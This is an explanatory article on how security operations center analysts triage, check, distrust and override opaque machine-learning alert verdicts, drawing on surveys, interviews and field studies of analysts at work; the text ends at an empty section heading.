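# Security analysts' distrust and override of opaque machine-learning verdicts

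## What does a security operations center do with a machine-learning verdict?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems for attacks and decides how to respond to the alerts its tools raise. SOCs buy most of these tools from outside vendors, and many now include machine-learning models, programs that learn to detect malicious activity from data instead of following rules written by a person. The model gives each event a verdict, which may be a label, such as "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or a risk score, a number or level that ranks how urgently the event needs attention. Often the product shows little besides the verdict, so the analyst has to decide whether to cut a colleague's laptop off from the network or close the alert without knowing what in the event produced the verdict.

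Analysts can accept a machine-learning verdict, check it, ignore it or overrule it. A mistake can leave an attacker inside the network for months, or make a department lose a day's work to an unnecessary precaution.

There are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organized in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American not-for-profit company MITRE. A small business may give the work to someone with other duties, while a large one may run several centers under a coordinating center. Other organizations hire a managed security provider, a company that runs a SOC for them, and some combine a provider with their own team (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, *99% False Positives*, 2022).

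### One alert, from sensor to closed ticket

Suppose a clerk in a finance department opens an invoice attached to an email. The document starts PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, and uses it to download a program from an address that no machine in the company has contacted before. An endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which runs on the clerk's laptop and records what programs do there, raises an alert.

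Other sensors might have caught the same activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists network detection and response (NDR) and user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) among the usual tools. NDR inspects traffic between machines, and UEBA compares users and devices with their normal patterns. MITRE considers data from endpoints, such as laptops and servers, generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion.

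At this point the SOC has only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, written by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, even a login or a software update. It defines an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks or threatens to break security law or policy. Analysts usually need to investigate further to tell whether an event is an incident.

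The alert then goes to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs and alerts from across the organization so that analysts can search and correlate them. The SIEM first converts the records to a common format, because one device may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". It then applies correlation rules to link related records. Here it might link the EDR alert to a mail log showing that twelve other employees received the same invoice. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that some practitioners call the result of this correlation an "alarm" and the output of a single tool an "alert", though "alert" commonly covers both. The SIEM can correlate only the data it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organization that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers,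 the machines that manage accounts and logins, and so cannot see events on the other two.

A first-tier analyst now triages the alert, reviewing it for the first time and deciding whether to close it, investigate further or escalate it. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, the analyst can take ownership of the case, change its severity, add comments and run a playbook, according to Microsoft's documentation. Nelson and colleagues use "playbook" to mean a set of steps for people to follow in a given situation, but in a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, it means a predefined sequence of actions that software carries out, such as quarantining a machine or revoking a password.

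Our analyst cannot explain the download and escalates. In the scheme that Ndichu and colleagues describe, second-tier analysts investigate incidents, and third-tier analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats. The second tier isolates the laptop, resets the clerk's password, blocks the address and removes the invoice from the other twelve inboxes. An incident response policy normally specifies which roles may disconnect equipment, and senior management may make the largest decisions itself, such as shutting down a critical service.

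Finally, the analyst writes up what happened and closes the ticket. Microsoft Sentinel requires the analyst to choose one of five reasons for closing it: true positive (suspicious activity), benign positive (suspicious but expected), false positive through incorrect alert logic, false positive through incorrect data, or undetermined. These labels may be almost the only evidence a SOC has of how often a tool is right. Each one records an analyst's judgment at the time, which may be wrong.

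### How a rule and a model each produce an alert

The EDR product could have raised its alert in two quite different ways.

A rule, or signature, is a written condition that raises an alert whenever an event meets it. Here the condition might be "an Office program starts PowerShell". The analyst sees the rule's name and the event that matched, such as Word starting PowerShell on a particular laptop at 9:42. If the analyst can read the rule's text, they can confirm the match from one line of a log. They can also see that the rule doesn't cover what the PowerShell command did.

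To train a model to classify files or commands, developers gather a large number of examples already labeled malicious or harmless and turn each into a list of measurements, such as a command's length, whether its text is scrambled, and how recently the web address it contacts was registered. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels reasonably well. The model then gives each new event a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more alerts on harmless activity.

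Other models work without examples of attacks. Microsoft describes a method in Sentinel that analyzes users' behavior over time, builds a baseline of legitimate activity and treats anything outside it as anomalous. The output includes the name of the anomaly rule and a numerical score. Microsoft cautions that an anomaly by itself does not necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior, and presents anomalies as additional signals for detection and investigation. An anomaly score therefore measures how unusual an activity is, not how likely it is to be an attack, though the two measures can look alike on a dashboard.

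For the clerk's laptop, the analyst might see "Malicious, 91" and a short title such as "suspicious script behavior". The 91 means a 91 percent chance of an attack only if the vendor has calibrated the score against real outcomes. A score that isn't a probability can still be useful for ranking events.

### Three sources of opacity

An analyst may not know why an alert was raised because the model is hard to interpret, the vendor keeps its logic secret, or someone else wrote the rule. Different things would help in each case.

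Some models are hard to interpret even for the people who built them. A model may combine hundreds of measurements using millions of learned numbers, with no single line that corresponds to "because Word started PowerShell", so giving the analyst the whole model would help very little. Software can estimate which measurements most influenced a given verdict, but the estimate is a separate calculation about the model and can also mislead.

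Vendors who keep their detection logic secret do so for commercial reasons, and the hidden logic can be simple or complicated. In a forum post about the product then called Azure Sentinel, Microsoft (2021) told customers that they could not see how its proprietary machine-learning rules worked or when they ran, and contrasted these with scheduled rules built on written queries. Older products can be just as closed. Alahmadi and colleagues describe commercial intrusion detection systems, which mostly match network traffic against signatures. Their alerts come with a one-sentence description, but the vendor does not disclose the matching logic. Vendors could remove this kind of opacity by disclosing more, at least where a person could read the hidden logic.

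Many SOCs take rules from vendors or the security community, some of them in Sigma, a shared format that software can translate into the query languages of different SIEMs. An analyst may be able to read the full text of a rule that someone else wrote and still not know why it fires at five failed logins rather than ten, or why it skips a particular server. To find out, the analyst needs documentation or a conversation with someone who knows the reason, and the rule's author may have left years ago.

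Strictly speaking, a verdict is opaque when the analyst cannot inspect the grounds for it, because the model is hard to interpret, the vendor keeps it secret, or both. A rule that is unfamiliar but readable does not produce an opaque verdict. In practice, an alert can involve both an unfamiliar rule and an opaque verdict. For example, a SIEM rule written by a departed colleague may fire whenever a vendor's secret model returns a score above 80.

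### False alarms, benign triggers and missed attacks

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its condition but is explained by legitimate activity in the organization. For example, a spreadsheet in the finance department might start PowerShell every night to fetch exchange rates, setting off a rule that alerts whenever an Office program starts PowerShell. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of a signature that finds outdated, vulnerable versions of Java in companies that have many of them. A reply on Microsoft's support forum adds penetration tests, in which a company has its own defenses attacked, and administrators who raise their access rights to make an approved change.

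A false alarm is an alert for a condition that did not occur. Expel, a managed security provider, gives its analysts the example of a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address belongs to Kentucky. Expel calls this a "false positive", a category it reserves for signatures that need rework, and labels correct but harmless matches "benign". Many people use "false positive" for both, so statistics about alert quality can mix two problems that need different responses. A SOC can fix a false alarm by correcting the rule or the data, but handling a benign match requires knowledge of the organization.

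The distinction is harder to apply to a learned model. If the product flags a login only as unusual and the login is harmless, the alert is a benign trigger. If it flags a harmless file as malware, the alert is a false alarm. If it shows only "high risk, 91", the analyst may have no way to tell what the score means.

The invented example below uses counts to define the remaining terms. In one day, a SOC's tools examine 100,000 events, ten of which are attacks.

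| Kind of event | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate, and meets an alert condition | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Legitimate, and meets no alert condition | 72 | 99,798 | 99,870 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Of the day's 200 alerts, 8 point to real attacks, 120 are benign triggers and 72 are false alarms. Another 2 attacks are missed because no tool raises an alert. Precision, the share of alerts that point to real attacks, is therefore 4 percent. The base rate, the share of all monitored events that are attacks, is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01 percent. A base rate that low reduces precision even when the detector is accurate.

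The phrase "false-positive rate" can mean different things. A vendor may mean the share of legitimate events that set off an alert (about 0.2 percent in the table). An analyst may mean the share of alerts that turn out not to be attacks (96 percent). Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious.

### What the analyst can do with the verdict

When the model returns "Malicious, 91", the analyst can accept the verdict and isolate the laptop. An analyst who never opens the events a model has labeled benign is also accepting all of those labels, though less visibly. Acceptance becomes over-reliance when the analyst skips checks that the tool's error rate warrants.

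The analyst can instead re-verify, which means checking the verdict against other evidence before acting on it. The analyst might read the laptop's process log, look up the downloaded file in a reputation service (a database of known good and bad files and addresses) or telephone the clerk. After re-verifying, the analyst still has to accept the verdict or depart from it.

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's verdict or recommended action. An analyst who investigates the alert, recognizes the nightly exchange-rate job and closes the ticket has overridden the tool downward. In an upward override, the tool labels a login benign, but the analyst escalates it because they know the employee is on a plane.

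An analyst who dismisses an alert closes or ignores it without investigating enough to know whether it was right, whereas an analyst who makes a downward override examines the verdict and rejects it. Either can leave a closed ticket marked "benign positive" with a brief comment, and the ticket may not show how much the analyst investigated. Counts of closed alerts alone therefore do not distinguish verdicts that analysts examined and rejected from those they dismissed.

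Finally, the analyst can ask for a rule, either a new detection with a condition everyone can read, to replace the model's verdict, or an exception that silences a known benign trigger. Microsoft documents how a Sentinel user can use a single incident to create a standing exception that automatically closes later matching incidents, and how the user can widen that exception from one network address to a range. One person's judgment about one alert is then applied to later alerts that nobody will look at.

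### Who else has a stake

Requests for rules go to the detection engineer, who writes, tests and maintains the SOC's detection rules and has to deal with the consequences of each exception. The SOC manager divides limited analyst hours among the alerts and chooses the measures by which others judge the team. MITRE warns that badly chosen measures can waste time or encourage harmful practices. A chief information officer or chief information security officer usually oversees the manager and must answer to the rest of the leadership for a breach, or for an outage the SOC caused by isolating the wrong machine. Such an outage harms the people who own the affected systems (here, the finance department). The vendor benefits when customers act on its detections, and when the logic behind them stays hidden from competitors and attackers.

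Analysts at a managed security provider watch other organizations' networks. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that outsiders can easily spot activity that would be abnormal anywhere but may miss subtler signs that in-house staff would recognize. But a provider can compare events across its customers, so it may detect an attack sooner than any one of them would alone. Nelson and colleagues advise customers to define in the contract what the provider may do on their behalf, including whether it may switch off a service at once to contain an incident.

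## What is the evidence that analysts distrust these verdicts?

In interviews and surveys, SOC staff often say that they distrust their detection tools. Much less evidence concerns machine-learning verdicts in particular, or shows that people distrust them because the reasons are hidden. Most of the interviewees' complaints are about tools that match signatures, and many interviewees were engineers or managers. Researchers watched analysts use machine-learning products in only one of the main studies. The six US Navy analysts in that study tried two products. They complained about the scores, and some misread them, but they were still keen to have both products at work.

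### Complaints about false positives

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online, 12 of whom had the job title of analyst. Senior managers forwarded the survey to their staff, so the sample wasn't random. The researchers used the answers mainly to choose topics for later interviews. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, and the table combines the two levels of agreement and the two of disagreement.

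| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| My monitoring tools frequently produce false positives | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| My monitoring tools frequently miss security events | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| I often have to decide whether automated alerts are accurate | 0 | 5 | 15 |
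| Detection and first analysis need a human in the loop | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Fourteen respondents said their tools often raise false positives, but only six called current intrusion detection systems inadequate. Some seem to have thought their tools still caught attacks despite the noise. Nearly all respondents said a human is needed, but that answer is harder to interpret because they do that job themselves. It is also weak evidence about learned models, because 18 of the 20 used intrusion detection systems and only two used machine-learning tools.

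The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, usually for about an hour each. Ten were analysts. Five of the SOCs belonged to managed security providers. Five were in the United Kingdom, one was in Bulgaria, and one was in India. The figure in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst at one of the British providers, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still has to look at them.

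That figure was one person's spoken estimate, and the researchers did not count any alarms. Ten survey respondents had also given estimates, and the paper reports two of them. One respondent estimated that 1 of every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 of every 200. If these estimates are right, the second respondent's tools were 25 times as precise as the first's.

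It is also uncertain what the 99 percent consists of. An incident responder at the Bulgarian provider said that most alarms come from benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the lead analyst's 99 percent is mostly benign triggers too. This is plausible, but it applies the responder's explanation to an estimate from someone at a different company.

One example from the interviewees shows how hard it can be to tell a benign trigger from a false alarm. A customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database. ("DROP TABLE" is the command that deletes a table.) The text matched the signature exactly, so this could be a benign trigger. But the alarm was for an attack that never happened, which makes it a false alarm. Either way, the analyst learns that this alarm is rarely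 worth opening, and could do so without thinking the tool is broken. The ambiguity may help explain why Kokulu and colleagues, in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem.

*Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) covers learned models more directly. It reports interviews with 18 security practitioners about tools that classify files, network traffic or websites as malicious or benign. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools. Only two of the 18 were analysts. Seven were managers, and the other nine were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester.

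Fifteen of the 18 participants saw advantages in how machine-learning tools classify events, mainly that the tools catch subtle patterns nobody could write a rule for. Seventeen saw disadvantages, mainly false positives. A manager with 25 years' experience said that customers annoyed by a tool's false-positive rate will "immediately throw it out". Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, since every tool misses some and another tool may catch them.

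Some of the distrust in these interviews was about automation in general. Six participants said that machine-learning tools should not work alone. One of the most cautious, a manager whose experience was with rule-based tools, admitted that his view came partly from reading science fiction. Such caution may well lead a manager to refuse to buy a product, but it isn't a judgment on any verdict he had seen.

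### Complaints about missing reasons

Mink and colleagues' interviews only partly supported the view, held in much of the research they reviewed, that the black-box nature of machine learning is the main obstacle to its use in security. Thirteen of the 18 participants thought machine-learning tools had poor usability, which included setup and debugging as well as understanding the output. When participants explained how they chose tools, ten mentioned usability and ten mentioned how well the tool classified events. These counts reflect what came up in open-ended conversation, so small differences between them mean little. But false positives clearly mattered at least as much as missing explanations.

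Participants also wanted different things from an explanation. The manager who talked about annoyed customers compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, which signals a problem without identifying it. He wanted to know what the problem was and what to do about it. Even if a list of the measurements that most influenced the model showed an analyst exactly why it had flagged a file, the analyst might still not know which machine to disconnect. Participants did not always find written rules easy to understand either, particularly when someone else had written them.

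The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help: highlighting the features behind a verdict, showing a confidence level, retrieving similar past cases, and highlighting the history of the file or address in question. At first, 14 to 16 of the 18 interviewees reacted favorably to each one. This is weak evidence of demand, because it is easy to approve of extra information in an interview. Some had reservations once they thought about using the explanations. One researcher said that a verdict with 72 percent confidence makes security people nervous, and an engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade someone to treat a real attack as a false positive. Showing more of a model's workings could therefore lower trust in it, and sometimes the lower trust would be justified.

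In the remarks the paper quotes, the two analysts in the sample were not especially hostile to machine learning. The more experienced one considered it a good way to deal with hundreds of thousands of alerts a day, more than people could process by hand. That analyst also saw a disconnect between an algorithm's output and what an analyst would do next.

Interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues give a plainer case of distrust caused by hidden reasons. Three interviewees, each from a different provider, complained that intrusion detection systems are black boxes. One, the Bulgarian incident responder, said he couldn't have "really high respect" for a product that didn't show why it had raised an alert. He did respect correlation rules, which SOC staff typically design themselves. His complaint was about vendors' secrecy, and the products he was discussing mostly match signatures. The complaint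 would presumably also apply to a machine-learning model whose workings were secret, but he wasn't describing one.

Even for these older tools, inaccuracy came up more often than secrecy. Five interviewees listed false alarms among the weaknesses of intrusion detection systems, four listed a lack of context, and three said "black box". The interviewers also asked why so few SOCs had adopted machine learning. The paper lists four reasons:

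- one lead analyst's general skepticism about commercial products that claim to use it
- the same analyst's expectation of many false alarms, since people don't behave identically every day
- the lack of any official body to certify a model's design
- a shortage of past data from the organization to train a model on

That list does not include missing explanations, though certification would be one way for a team to gain confidence in a model it cannot inspect.

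The researchers derived from these findings five properties of a good alarm, whose initials spell REACT. An alarm should be reliable, meaning that the tool separates false alarms from benign triggers and learns from analysts' corrections. It should be explainable to someone who isn't a machine-learning expert. It should be analytical, supporting the analyst's own questions and reasoning, and contextual, taking account of the network and the business, down to the customer's working hours. Finally, it should be transferable, meaning that the organization can adapt the detection to its own systems.

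Explainability is one of five requirements, and a vendor could meet it fully and still send thousands of useless alerts. The researchers offer the list as advice to designers of machine-learning tools, although it came mostly from complaints about signatures and SIEMs. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether analysts would trust a model that followed it.

### What satisfaction surveys measure

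Interviews with 18 or 21 people cannot show how common an opinion is. The best-known larger study is the annual SOC survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. Respondents grade the technologies they use, and SANS converts the grades to a score out of 4, like an American grade point average.

Machine learning has done badly in these surveys for years. Alahmadi and colleagues report that respondents to the 2019 edition were generally dissatisfied with artificial intelligence (AI) and machine-learning tools because the tools produced frequent false positives and required so much skilled labor. According to Mink and colleagues, respondents to the 2022 edition did not rate these tools among the most effective.

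*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that "[o]f the three AI/ML technologies measured, two ranked at the very bottom." One of the two was generative language tools, which scored 2 out of 4. EDR ranked first and was the only technology to score above 3. The survey covered 457 security teams, according to *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report*, a page from Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs. Among the respondents, 56 described themselves as SOC analysts and 110 as security administrators or security analysts.

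The bottom ranking doesn't establish that analysts distrust opaque verdicts, because respondents could have graded the tools low for other reasons. A language tool that drafts reports or answers questions may never label an event malicious. Crowley attributes the ranking to AI tools being new and to organizations often adopting them without a clear owner, enough budget or a plan for fitting them into daily work. He doesn't mention opacity. His explanation is also an interpretation, but it fits his finding that about 40 percent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools outside any defined SOC process.

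The high grade for EDR weakens the case that opacity explains the poor grade for "AI/ML tools". Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) note in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* that EDR products commonly use machine learning. Because the survey grades EDR separately, a respondent could give "AI/ML tools" a poor grade and EDR an excellent one while relying on a learned model every day. EDR had also done well a year earlier, scoring 3.1 out of 4 according to BizTechReports' *2024 SANS SOC Survey Reveals Critical Trends and Technologies in Cyber Defense*. If hidden reasoning were enough to put people off, EDR should have received lower grades. But EDR's activity records give analysts something to check the verdict against, and respondents graded the whole product.

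*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports 444 respondents, but only about 150 completed the section on satisfaction. SOC analysts were the largest single role, at 86 people, according to the SANS Institute's web page for the survey. EDR again had the highest satisfaction. The AI chapter reports use but gives no satisfaction grades. It found that 79 percent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools and 36 percent had made them a defined part of operations. By this edition, Crowley was more worried about trust than distrust. He writes that the biggest AI risk in the SOC is "an analyst who trusts one" of these tools.

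Companies that sell to SOCs also quote such surveys, not always carefully. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* cites a separate SANS survey in which 63 percent of respondents reported significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. Swimlane, which sells security automation software, concludes that only 37 percent trust AI. That doesn't follow, because a person can trust a tool to sort suspicious emails while reporting that it misses other attacks, and someone who reports no shortcomings may never have used it. The article also recommends AI that explains itself at every step. The SOC surveys have commercial ties too. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, sponsored the 2025 edition. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but they come from volunteers, so a small change in rank from one year to the next could easily reflect who happened to answer.

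### What analysts did while researchers watched

Fieldwork can show whether people act on the opinions they give in surveys. Sundaramurthy and colleagues used anthropological methods, which involve spending long periods among the people being studied. According to a summary by Oesch and colleagues, the project covered four academic and corporate SOCs over three and a half years. The researchers concluded that a new tool becomes part of the work only if it meets the requirements of analysts and their managers, including unstated ones. In related work, the same group traced analysts' burnout to management problems such as the way SOCs assess performance.

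Analysts may leave a tool unused because it adds a step to a process on which managers judge them, and this could look like distrust to an outsider. The fieldwork is valuable because it covers real shifts over several years. But Mink and colleagues note that it dealt with SOC tools in general, so it cannot show whether analysts treat a model's verdict differently from a signature's.

Oesch and colleagues watched six analysts from US Navy security operations centers use machine-learning tools on the National Cyber Range, a closed test network in Florida. The researchers simulated a network of about 1,000 addresses, with artificial users who sent email and browsed the web. An attacking team planted malware, stole administrator credentials, moved to other machines and copied out data. The analysts tried to follow the attacks, using one tool at a time in 75-minute sessions, and described their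 thinking aloud while a researcher took notes.

One tool, a commercial product that the researchers could not name for contractual reasons, extracted files from network traffic and scored each from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). It also displayed a confidence level, which was always 100 percent. One analyst found this suspicious and asked, "Why trust this score?" The analyst said the score seemed accurate but wanted more information about why the tool considered a file malicious, which suggests an objection to the verdict's opacity rather than its accuracy.

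The other tool, Situ, came from a government laboratory and scored how unusual network traffic was. The analysts used its scores in different ways. One chose a cutoff and focused on traffic that scored above it, except connections that had carried little data. Another looked at which of Situ's models had contributed most to a score, but mainly followed links between addresses. A third understood that the anomalies should add up to a sequence of attacker actions, but couldn't tell which ones to pursue. The researchers had explained the scoring and taken questions before the test, but only one of the six analysts said afterward that they understood it.

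They also counted false conclusions, cases in which an analyst judged harmless activity to be malicious. On average these made up 57 percent of an analyst's conclusions with Situ and 28 percent with the commercial tool. One cause was that some analysts treated unusual traffic as malicious. The analyst who had asked why anyone should trust the commercial tool's score had the worst result with Situ, with four false conclusions out of five. This is one person using a different tool, but it suggests that a skeptical remark is a poor predictor of how someone will handle the next score.

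The test probably made analysts more likely to see an attack where there was none. They had reason to expect one in every session, and their mistakes didn't disrupt anyone's work. In a working SOC, almost every alert is harmless and a mistaken response can leave someone without a laptop for a day, so the same analysts might be more inclined to dismiss an alert.

Their stated attitudes were surprisingly favorable. In the questionnaire after each session, every comment on whether they would use Situ at work was positive, and for the commercial tool positive comments outnumbered negative ones by about eleven to one. Comments on the alerts themselves were more mixed, with a little over three positive for each negative. Situ scored 65 and the commercial tool 57 on a standard 100-point usability scale, where 68 is about average. Some of the enthusiasm, at least for Situ, may have been politeness,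 since three of the study's eight authors had also co-written a 2018 paper presenting it.

### Can the studies separate opacity from error?

To learn whether analysts distrust a tool for its errors or for its hidden reasoning, researchers would need to vary accuracy and explanation separately, and none of these studies did. An analyst who objects to errors should come to trust an equally opaque tool that is usually right, while one who objects to hidden reasoning should still doubt it, or at least keep asking for reasons. Mink and colleagues only described explanations to their participants, and the two tools on the Navy's test network differed in what they detected as well as in how much they revealed.

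In daily work the two complaints are also hard to separate, because each makes the other worse. When a product gives no reason for an alarm, the analyst has to search through logs or raw network traffic to find out whether it is false, so every false positive takes more work. If the tool were almost always right, the missing reason would matter less often. This suggests that false positives are the main cause of distrust and that opacity aggravates it, which fits the interviews fairly well. A few people, such as the Bulgarian incident responder, also object to secrecy itself.

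It is uncertain how well these findings describe analysts who triage a machine-learning model's alerts all day, because the studies reached so few of them. The survey, the 18 interviews and the Navy test together identify at most ten analysts with experience of machine-learning tools. Six are the Navy analysts and two are in Mink's sample. The other two are survey respondents who used such tools but may not be analysts, since the paper doesn't link their job titles to that answer. Alahmadi's SOCs were mostly British and mostly in the security industry, while Mink and colleagues recruited nobody from the European Economic Area or mainland China because of privacy law. Interviews published in 2026 have added analysts who work with language-model assistants, but distrusting a conversational assistant that gives reasons for its answers is different from distrusting a score of 91 with no explanation.

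## How do analysts check a verdict they cannot see into?

Analysts usually check the event instead of the model. An analyst who doesn't know why a product returned "Malicious, 91" can still find out which machine was involved, what else it did that minute, who was using it and whether the same alert fired last week. The answers come mostly from logs and records that the model did not produce, so the analyst can use them to resolve the alert without an explanation of the score.

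### From a score to a closed ticket

Suppose a network sensor, rather than the EDR product on the laptop, had detected the clerk's download. The alert would give a score of 91, an internal address, an external address and a time, 9:42, but it wouldn't name the machine or the person using it. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the lookups analysts do next in a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as first-tier analysts.

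The analyst looks up the external address in reputation services such as VirusTotal, which collects many security vendors' verdicts on a file, domain or address. A bad reputation is evidence of an attack, but a clean one is harder to interpret because the attacker may have rented the address too recently for anyone to have reported it.

Next, the analyst searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address around 9:42 and reads what happened just before and after. Writing the search can be slow. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports on six months of fieldwork in a multinational company's SOC, where the SIEM vendor supplied an AI tool for writing queries. The tool had little access to the company's own logs, so its queries stayed close to the examples in online documentation.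 The researchers built a replacement, but its first version put generic or invented values into queries because it could not take in the details of an alert. Such an error could make a query search for the wrong machine and return nothing, which an analyst might mistake for evidence that the activity was harmless.

The analyst must then trace the internal address to a device and its owner. Many networks lend addresses to machines for a limited time, so the address that belonged to the clerk's laptop at 9:42 may belong to a visitor's phone by lunchtime. The DHCP lease log records which hardware held the address at 9:42, and a device register links that hardware to a person. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and a mistake about the time can lead the analyst to the wrong person.

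Past tickets may show that colleagues have closed the same alert before, and why. Relying on them saves a lot of work when the earlier analyst was right, but it can also lead analysts to repeat an earlier mistake.

Finally, the analyst saves the evidence. At the university, analysts always attached screenshots of VirusTotal, the SIEM and their other sources to the report. A reviewer could then see what the analyst had seen, even if the reputation service's rating changed the next day.

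Not everyone works in this order. Some of the university's analysts looked up every external address before opening the internal logs. Others identified the machine first and skipped the reputation services if the traffic had an ordinary explanation, such as a software update. Either way, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab into another and waiting.

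### What junior analysts look at

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed record of these investigations. The researchers watched five interns at a commercial European SOC, each with about three months' experience. They took 178 harmless alerts from the SOC's real data and produced another 22 by replaying traffic from ten attacks. Two analysts investigated each alert while thinking aloud, for 400 investigations in total.

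The table shows how many investigations included each kind of information and where it came from. One investigation can count under several sources.

| Information | Any source | SIEM | Outside tools | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| What the rule detects and whether it matters to this customer | 210 | 203 | 30 | 13 |
| Related or earlier alerts | 192 | 139 | 0 | 87 |
| What the internal machine was doing | 387 | 387 | 25 | 49 |
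| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 233 | 185 | 160 | 35 |

All the alerts came from written rules, so these verdicts were not opaque. In almost half of the investigations, the analysts gathered no information about what the rule detected or whether it was relevant, often because they already knew the rule. But they almost always looked at what the internal machine was doing. This suggests that analysts would do much of the same checking even if every vendor published its detection logic.

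Investigations took a median of four actions, and investigations of real attacks took a median of eight. Harmless alerts took fewer partly because one fact could be enough to dismiss them. In 24 investigations, the analyst dismissed the alert without needing to find out whether the site was malicious, because the web server had returned a "404" error, meaning that the supposedly malicious page wasn't there.

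The analysts often remarked that an alert was common, but the researchers saw an analyst search the SIEM to check how often one had fired only once. So when analysts compared an alert with past tickets, they mostly relied on what an intern could remember from three months of work.

The interns also worked in very different ways. One went back and forth eight times between opening a log and checking an address's reputation, partly because they kept opening the wrong log. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) had earlier found in *Give Me Structure* that first-tier analysis relies mainly on unwritten knowledge. They proposed a fixed order: check that the alert is relevant, look for related alerts, examine the internal machine, then look for evidence of the attack. Following this order raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167 percent, enough to turn odds of 3 to 1 into 8 to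 1.

For the 2025 study, the researchers built this order into a panel in the SIEM, with ready-made searches for information such as an alert's history. About a year after the first experiment, four new interns used the panel in 36 investigations. They gathered information about related or earlier alerts in 89 percent of them, compared with 48 percent in the first experiment. On real attacks they needed a median of 5.5 actions instead of eight. They took no fewer actions on harmless alerts, and sometimes kept looking after they had enough information to close one. The reduction in actions is uncertain because both experiments had few participants, and they were different people each time. The greater use of history is more convincing because the panel put that search one click away.

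### When is a second opinion independent?

A second tool is useful as a check only if it can be right when the first is wrong. A VirusTotal result is a collection of verdicts from vendors, possibly including the one that raised the alert, and many of those verdicts are as opaque as the score of 91. Vendors may also buy the same lists of bad addresses or train their models on one another's labels. If ten vendors flag an address, as many as nine may be repeating the tenth's judgment.

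The invented SOC from earlier had 200 alerts in a day, 8 of them real attacks. Suppose the analyst looks up all 200 in a second tool, which flags 7 of the 8 attacks. If its errors are unrelated to the first tool's and it flags 5 percent of the 192 harmless alerts, that is about 10 false alarms. An alert that both tools flag then has a 7 in 17 chance of being an attack, or 41 percent. But if the second tool shares sources with the first and repeats half of its false alarms, it flags 96 harmless alerts instead of 10. The chance falls to 7 in 103, or about 7 percent, which is hardly better than the 4 percent chance before the lookup.

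Clean results can mislead too. In the independent case, about 183 alerts come back clean and only one is an attack. If the attackers use new addresses and the service recognizes just 2 of the 8, about 188 alerts come back clean and 6 of them are attacks. A clean result then lowers the chance of an attack only from 4 percent to about 3. In most of the few tickets where the university's analysts and their AI assistant flatly disagreed, the main question was also how much weight a clean reputation deserves.

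To use a second tool's verdict well, an analyst would need to know how often the two tools make the same mistakes, and can't learn this from the vendors' names. *Survey Perspective* (2025), an overview of explainable AI in threat intelligence, reports that analysts get conflicting or redundant alerts from different vendors' AI products. Conflicts suggest that the products are not copies of one another. Redundant alerts are ambiguous, because two products may have caught the same attack separately or drawn on the same source.

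Log records, such as a DHCP lease or a list of the programs that ran on a laptop, can be incomplete, but they don't reproduce a model's mistaken verdict about an address. This is true even of the activity log from the EDR product that produced the score, as long as the log records what ran and the analyst judges it for themselves. A phone call to the clerk is even more independent. Kersten's interns relied on outside tools mainly for evidence about attackers and got nearly everything about the internal machine from the SIEM, so most of their checking probably did not depend on another vendor's opinion.

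### An assistant that attached its evidence

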